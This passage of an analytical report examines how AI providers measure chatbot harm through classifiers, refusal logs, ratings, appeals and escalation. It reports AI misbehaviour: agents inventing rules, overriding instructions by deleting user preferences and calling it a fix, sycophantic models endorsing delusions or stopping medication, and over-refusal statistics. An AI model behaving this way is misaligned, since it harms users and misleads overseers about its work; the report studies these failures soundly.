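| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies for this comparison and agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. This is only moderately good, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time if half the replies were desirable. Some of the disagreement reflects differences of professional opinion about what to tell a person in crisis, so a better classifier would not remove it.

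The clinicians' ratings are the most useful of the three results because they depend least on software that applies OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the automated test that graded the result. A large gain on that test shows that the training worked as OpenAI intended, but not that users were better off. The gains in live traffic are also hard to judge because OpenAI gives the percentage fall without the starting rate. If 5% of replies to people in distress were undesired before the update, a 65% fall would leave 17,500 undesired replies in every million, compared with 1,750 if the starting rate was 0.5%.

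Moore and colleagues could read the chatbot's replies, most of them from GPT-4o, in their 19 histories. After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence after only 17% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% elsewhere. Because all these percentages come from a few dozen messages by a few people whose experiences went badly, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, they cannot show how common such replies are among all users in distress.

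Calculating a rate of harm requires a figure for exposure, which is missing or secret for most AI harms, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. In their worked example, the harm is a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the exposure is the number of conversations in which people seek support for such thoughts. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users therefore describes exposure, though it is easy to mistake for a count of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search a public incident database for harmful replies in 2025, the matches included an entry based on an OpenAI statement about user numbers.

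### Distorted beliefs and delegated decisions

A chatbot may harm someone in a conversation that shows no sign of crisis, for example by confirming a false belief or making decisions that the person later wishes they had made alone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

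Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system could wrongly convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which would distort their view of reality. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, which would distort their values. Or it could write a public comment for them that misstates their position, which would distort their actions.

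A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For moderate and severe cases, it also looked for evidence in the conversation that the distortion had happened, such as an expression of regret. The severe rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

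| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

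The figure for actions in the last column is slightly higher than the severe rate because that column includes moderate cases. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that volume, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion.

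Distortion of reality usually began with a belief the user already held. Claude agreed emphatically, the user built on the answer, and the claims grew more elaborate. In some conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that a user's family or the government was persecuting them. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Distortion of actions more often involved messages Claude had written for users to send to a partner or relative. Some users sent them and came back to say the words had not felt like their own.

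Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never tell the chatbot. Labelling errors could push the figures in either direction. Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would pass whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate. Confusing moderate with severe also counts as agreement, even though the severe rates are the study's main result.

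Some of the flagged conversations also fit the definitions poorly. One group flagged for moderate potential for action distortion had asked for complete news articles to publish on social media. This may be bad for readers, but the people who asked probably did not lose control of their own decisions. The search for users who treated Claude as a master also picked up users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and say that their method gives a broad picture of behaviour, not precise rates.

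Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The share was roughly 5% for health and also for society and culture, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if its chatbot handled conversations about relationships or health no differently.

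### Change over time and user ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues studied trends in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain the whole increase.

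The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 40 others are complaints about plain mistakes. If better models eliminate those mistakes, the complaints disappear and the disempowering share rises from 5% to more than 8%, even though the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

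For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or judged in ways that conflicted with their own values, probably because many of these conversations included regret. A company that relied on user satisfaction to detect harm would tend to miss users who were misled and did not know it.

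High ratings could also make the problem worse if a company trains its models to produce the answers that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested this using an Anthropic preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they used it to score up to 32 answers and selected the one with the highest score. In this small test, the selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

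### Attachment to chatbots

Estimates of how many people depend emotionally on chatbots measure different things. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of attachment that may come at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic estimate that 2.9% of Claude conversations are "affective", which includes any search for emotional support, advice or companionship. Most such conversations may be harmless. The two figures don't show which chatbot's users are more dependent, because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations.

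The donated histories show severe attachment in more detail because they include many conversations by the same person. Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message and had one of Google's Gemini models apply the definitions to 4,761 conversations. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. It is unclear from the histories whether romantic talk keeps people chatting or whether people who are already deeply involved both talk longer and become more romantic.

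These messages are hard to classify, even for people. On a sample of 560 messages, the program's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.61 on a similar scale. Two researchers read every message the program had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 62%. They confirmed 85% of those flagged for suicidal thoughts. A smaller share of the program's flags for violent thoughts would be correct in ordinary traffic, where such thoughts are presumably rarer.

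### What agents do

An agent may cause harm through an action that never appears in a conversation a human reads. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also judged that a human was involved in some way in 73% of calls, with a rate of 67% on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. When Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, most were low-risk. Nearly half of the calls involved software engineering.

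These figures describe the risk of harm and do not count accidents. Anthropic could see only isolated calls, often without the rest of the task, so it could not tell whether a customer's agent had traded cryptocurrency or only simulated the trade. It believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. Its privacy rules also prevented it from checking the labels by reading the data.

The small share of irreversible calls can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because agents make many calls per task. *AgentLogs* (2026), a public collection of records from coding agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 tool calls per session. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and occurred at random, about 31% of sessions of that length would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Coding agents on GitHub also differ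 from Anthropic's customers as a whole. Still, a customer could judge the danger better from a rate per task than from a rate per call.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors people missed. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. This averages fewer than two sessions per person, so the study offers little information on how any one user's reliance develops.

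Anyone can examine the records in *AgentLogs* and dispute a label. It contains 28.5 million tool calls, which researchers could search for destructive commands or for agents that reported success after a failure. But GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs, so results would apply mainly to that product. A quarter of the sessions also do not record which model was in use.

### Who can check the figures

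Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's or Anthropic's measurements, because only the companies have the conversations. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Who's in Charge?* among its 2026 papers, but peer review helps little here, because a reviewer can assess the method without being able to tell whether Claude labelled a given conversation correctly. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating instructions, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own traffic, although differences between the companies' users would still affect the results.

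Companies also decide what to measure and when to publish it. OpenAI released its prevalence figures in an announcement of product improvements. The next month, according to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against it, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. A company in this position has reasons to define harm narrowly and to report the measures on which it has improved. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish the results of safety studies whatever they show.

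Even if a company publishes figures regularly, they may not form a usable trend. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. If it reports a lower share of suicidal conversations next year, the cause could be fewer such conversations or a stricter definition. To tell which, it would have to keep running the old method alongside the new one, or apply the new method to a saved sample of conversations from 2025.

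## Refusals, ratings and complaints as evidence

Refusals, thumbs-down ratings and complaints point a provider to conversations that may involve problems. Collecting these signals costs far less than running a classifier on all traffic. But what a provider can learn from them depends on how strict the filters are, who rates answers and who complains, all of which change over time.

### What a refusal log holds

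A request can fail in several ways, and a useful log distinguishes them. The model may decline in its own words. A separate filter may block the request or stop the answer partway. The system may pass the request to a weaker model, or the model may do only part of the task. Filter blocks are easy to count because the provider's software triggers them, but a refusal in the model's own words is ordinary text, so another classifier may have to recognise it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that several classifiers can run at once on Claude.ai, each for a specific type of harm. The log should therefore also record which classifier acted.

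Users need to know about these interventions too. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the company's published account of the model's safety tests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the card disclosed that the system would silently downgrade some requests about developing advanced AI. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic promised that such requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Developers who call the model from their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. While the downgrade was hidden, users could notice only a worse answer, and any complaints would have seemed to be about the model's quality.

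### Why the refusal rate is ambiguous

A refusal rate, like a classifier's flag rate, combines correct decisions with mistaken ones. If 1% of requests are harmful and the system refuses 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the refusal rate is about 1%.

That refusal rate would double if harmful requests rose to 2.1% of traffic, or if a stricter filter began to refuse 1.1% of harmless requests. It would also double with no change in misuse or the filter if security professionals came to make up 5% of traffic and the system refused a fifth of their legitimate questions. Repeated attempts also inflate the count, because someone who rewords a question four times may add four refusals. A fall in the rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that attackers have found a wording that the system doesn't refuse.

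To separate these explanations, reviewers have to read a sample of refused requests and a sample of answered ones. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 of a million requests. Reviewers read 1,000 of the refused requests and find that 200 were harmless. They also read 10,000 of the answered requests and find 10 that were harmful and received real help. Scaling up both samples gives these estimates:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
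|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Answered | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |
| Total | 8,990 | 991,010 | 1,000,000 |

The system therefore refuses about 89% of harmful requests and 0.2% of harmless ones. Reviewers who read only the refusals would learn that a fifth of them were mistaken, but nothing about the 990 harmful requests that the system answered. If the review of answered requests had found 80 harmful cases instead of 10, the refusal log would be the same, but the system would be refusing only half of all harmful requests.

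As with a classifier, the missed cases are harder to estimate. There were probably between 1,750 and 2,250 wrongful refusals, but finding ten missed harms in a sample of 10,000 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 500 to 1,800.

### Published refusal figures

Figures from live use are scarce. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure covers every session in which the safeguards acted, rightly or wrongly, and not just blocked greetings, as the headline suggests. The reported share of sessions can also be much higher than the share of requests affected. If every session had 20 requests and the safeguards acted on one request in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be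 0.25% of requests.

Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports very low rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) in areas such as user well-being and bias. This is consistent with the figure from live use, because a separate filter can block a request that the model itself would have answered. An over-refusal test that leaves out the filters will not count those blocks.

Test results also depend heavily on the prompts. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the prompts that the benchmark classes as benign. Neither figure is an estimate of how often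 Opus 4.5 refused ordinary customers' requests.

Models that rarely refuse benign prompts can differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous ones. On *RefusalBench*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of benign prompts and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3%. On dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, Gemini refused 17% and Grok 82%. The benchmark counts these refusals as correct, though a researcher with a legitimate purpose might disagree.

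In system cards from the summer of 2026, the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones varies by subject, so a single average over all subjects would hide it. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to most harmful requests while keeping one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic also reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate ones too.

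### Clusters of refused requests

Grouping refused requests by topic, as Clio does with ordinary conversations, can show which topics account for a rise in refusals. The number of accounts behind a group and the date it began can help explain the cause. Suppose a filter for chemical weapons blocks 500 similar requests in a week. If they come from six accounts that keep rewording the same question, somebody is probably trying to get round the filter. If they come from 480 unrelated accounts and began on the day engineers updated the filter, the update is the more likely cause. A news story or a school assignment can also send hundreds of people to the same topic at once, so reviewers still have to read some of the requests.

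When misuse causes the refusals, the most important request may be missing from the refusal log because the system answered it. If a person succeeds on the tenth attempt, the log shows only the nine refusals, and an investigator has to check the account's answered requests to find the tenth.

A faulty filter is easiest to recognise when it blocks something trivial. According to The Executive Brief, the Fable 5 complaints included blocks on the first turn of a conversation, and the article's headline example is a greeting. "Hello" is harmless, so a few such blocks on unrelated accounts are good evidence of an error. The cause may be other text that the application sends with the greeting, such as stored notes about the user, so the log should include the whole request.

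### Appeals against account bans

An appeal adds the view of the person the provider has penalised. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. This can be compared with two older sets of figures, one in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and one from the company's January 2026 report, as cited in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

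| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, reviewers may have become more lenient, or different kinds of users may have started to appeal. The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while later editions add breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. The January 2026 edition already had the wider list, so the change in wording does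 not explain the latest jump.

Appeals give only a loose estimate of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals are 0.4% of the bans in the same half-year. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent users may open another account or move to a competitor instead of appealing. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested bans would narrow the range much more than counting further appeals.

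Appeals succeed much more often on social media. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally. Those decisions include removing a post or making it less visible, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

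Ratings are more common than appeals, but few users leave them, and those who do are not typical. If 10% of answers displease users, and 6% of displeased users leave a rating compared with 2% of satisfied ones, a quarter of all ratings will be thumbs down. Comparing ratings for two versions of a model avoids much of this problem if rating habits stay the same, but it still measures only whether people liked the answers.

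In April 2025 OpenAI relied on such a comparison when it released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and endorsed their mistakes. This tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how memory and recent data were handled. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy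 in check.

OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

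A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely, and the new reward had trained the model to get that approval. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and testing, so the test was a poor independent check on the training. The testers' unease was vague and came from few people, but it did not depend on those ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples online. Dai and colleagues recount that ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which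 took about 24 hours.

Dai and colleagues credit the public complaints with alerting OpenAI. OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say which of these was decisive. The complaints clearly added information that the A/B test lacked, since people described what the model had said and why it was dangerous. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

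Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for some updates, in which volunteers would comment before the launch. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, which it had not done proactively for this update. Announcements help monitoring because users who know when the model changed can connect a new problem to the change.

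### Complaints about faults that come and go

Sycophancy affected so many conversations that users could easily find and share examples. Complaints are harder to interpret when a fault is intermittent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A different fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Another change around the same time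 exposed a bug in the software that selects each next word. Under certain conditions, a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes dropped the most probable one, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. A simple calculation shows why. If users complain *k* times as often about a faulty answer as about a normal one, and a share *q* of answers is faulty, total complaints rise by a factor of

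1 + (*k* − 1) × *q*.

If a faulty answer is five times as likely as a sound one to draw a complaint, a fault in 0.8% of answers raises complaints by about 3%, which ordinary daily fluctuation could easily hide. A fault in 16% of answers raises them by 64%. Anthropic noticed a jump in negative reports on 29 August but did not immediately connect it to that day's server change, because the change seemed routine.

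The share of requests affected is also a poor guide to how many people met the fault. On 9 September, Anthropic reported on its status page that the problem had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Yet about 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This can happen even at a low error rate when people send many messages. The errors also clustered, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

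Anthropic's standard tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis, because they limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. An angry post without the conversation attached therefore gave them little to investigate. A thumbs down in the app or a bug report from Claude Code was more useful. Anthropic kept these limits. It promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live system, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

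### The same problem in 2026

A similar episode followed within months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding products:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to reduce delays. It reversed the decision on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
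- On 26 March it introduced a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests than the one used before release showed a 3% drop on one measure.

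Anthropic again had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from staff, even when they tested the public version. The company says it was able to diagnose the faults because users sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce.

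During this investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and measured the effect of each removal, a technique called ablation. This was a clear improvement in method because ablation can identify the cause of a decline that users have complained about. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the quality of answers. It also wants more employees to use exactly the version that customers have.

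Outsiders criticised how long the explanation took. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says the company silently degraded the product for seven weeks, leaving users to assume the problem was their own. Anthropic did explain the March change to the default in a message inside the product, so "silently" is not quite right for that change. The delay still matters for monitoring because people who blame themselves for bad results have no reason to report them.

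### When users misidentify the cause

Users can notice a real problem but mistake its cause. In late November 2026, developers claimed that Claude was deliberately sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this and, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), attributed some of the reports to "excess caution", in which Claude invents extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own work.

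The most detailed complaint came from Keeper, a matchmaking company. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude to keep every preference members had stated about looks unless it reduced accuracy. Within two hours, helper agents had labelled ethnicity a protected trait and set aside ethnicity and skin tone. Two days later, a reviewing agent concluded that a human should decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway, and Claude described the result as a fix. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

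A refusal log would contain no record of this, because Claude never declined anything. Keeper found the change only after its founder asked a competing model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check the code for sabotage by Claude. The request was leading, and Neon also summarised the evidence, so the claim that Claude acted intentionally is weak. The claim that the software dropped preferences, contrary to instructions, is stronger because engineers can check it against the code and the work logs. A provider could search for such cases by comparing what a user asked an agent to do with what the agent changed, rather than with what it reported.

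Formal complaints call for the same caution. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish the number of notices they receive about illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that its table sorts these notices by the violation the sender alleged. When OpenAI reviewed the notices, it sometimes found a different violation or none. A rise in one category may therefore reflect how people fill in the form rather than more violations of that kind.

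### Harm that the user welcomes

Ratings detect answers that people dislike, and complaints are more likely to reveal faults that people can see and describe. Some visible faults also draw more public complaints than others. Dai and colleagues point out that examples of sycophancy spread easily on social media because the problem seemed to affect everybody and the examples were funny or outrageous. A fault that affects only people with one uncommon illness has neither of these features, so it is less likely to draw public complaints.

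Ratings and complaints don't reveal harm that the user welcomes. Someone who is glad to hear that they can stop their medication may press thumbs up and never complain. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs.

Detecting this kind of harm requires a judgement that does not depend on whether the user was pleased. Experts can provide one by reviewing conversations, but their findings depend on the standard they apply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health measures for that model test only whether an answer broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the person.

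Users' posts can at least show where to look, even when they are not complaints. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum in which posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They say someone could have noticed this almost as it happened, although such posts cannot establish how common the use was or what caused the increase. A year later, in its account of the sycophancy failure, OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and that it had seen less of this use even a year earlier.

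## From an automatic flag to human review and police referral

Someone planning an attack is unlikely to complain about a chatbot's answers, so ratings and complaints rarely reveal such cases. The provider may be the only other party with a record of the plan. It then has to decide whether to warn or ban the user, and whether to tell a parent or the police. Passing a flagged case to people with more authority, inside or outside the company, is called escalation.

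### The steps at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects and reviews possible breaches of its rules. Classifiers, blocklists and other automated systems monitor what users write and how they behave. When a system flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer examines the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any earlier pattern of behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or send it for closer review. If the breach is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

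Staff further investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm, assessing the risk against structured criteria that the post does not list. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, but the risk must be both imminent and credible. A detailed plan for next year may be credible but not imminent, and a threat to kill someone tonight may be an outburst rather than a credible threat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

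In the January edition of its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and bans as possible penalties. It also publishes the number of bans, appeals and child-safety reports, and says it handles government requests for data in accordance with the law. It gives neither a threshold for contacting the police on its own initiative nor the number of such referrals, so the page can't be used to compare its practice with OpenAI's.

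### Conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police concerns harm to other people, not self-harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the same distinction in an earlier version of the policy, under which ChatGPT directed users who wrote about hurting themselves to sources of help, while threats against others went to human reviewers.

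OpenAI has since begun notifying parents of teenagers who may be in acute distress. If a parent has linked their account to their child's, and both the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of such distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent learns only what is necessary to support the child and can't read the conversations. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could receive such notices.

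These notices reach someone only if the family or the user has set them up beforehand. If staff spent five minutes reading the conversations of each of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users who show signs of possible suicidal planning, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers.

Several families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT conversations about suicide and self-harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but nobody intervened. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* reports a later case, brought by Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in Montreal in July 2025, more than a year after she first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. Carrier alleges that the chatbot at first urged Alice to seek help but later echoed her distrust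 of helplines, saying they could "feel downright dangerous". She wants the court to order "hard stops" in self-harm conversations and independent safety audits. No court has tested her allegations.

A hard stop would keep the chatbot from reinforcing someone's despair over many more messages. It would also cut off a person who may be talking to nobody else, so its value depends on whether a human takes over when the chat ends.

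### Child-abuse reports and organised misuse

Companies report child sexual abuse material far more often than threats of violence. In the United States, they send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts the number of its reports at 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Many of these cases require less guesswork about intentions than threats do, because possessing the material is itself a crime. Software can also recognise known images by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

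Even these figures are not counts of offenders, because OpenAI says in its report for the first half of 2025 that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. Changes in detection can also affect the totals. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described using hash-matching to find known material. The January 2026 edition adds classifiers, which can also recognise new images. The eightfold rise may therefore reflect better detection more than an increase in abuse.

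Companies publish case studies of organised misuse, such as fraud and propaganda. According to an OpenAI update by Nimmo and colleagues, the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The February 2026 edition described banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These reports can help other companies recognise the same methods, but they cannot show how common misuse is, because OpenAI chooses the cases and cannot include networks it failed to detect.

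### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

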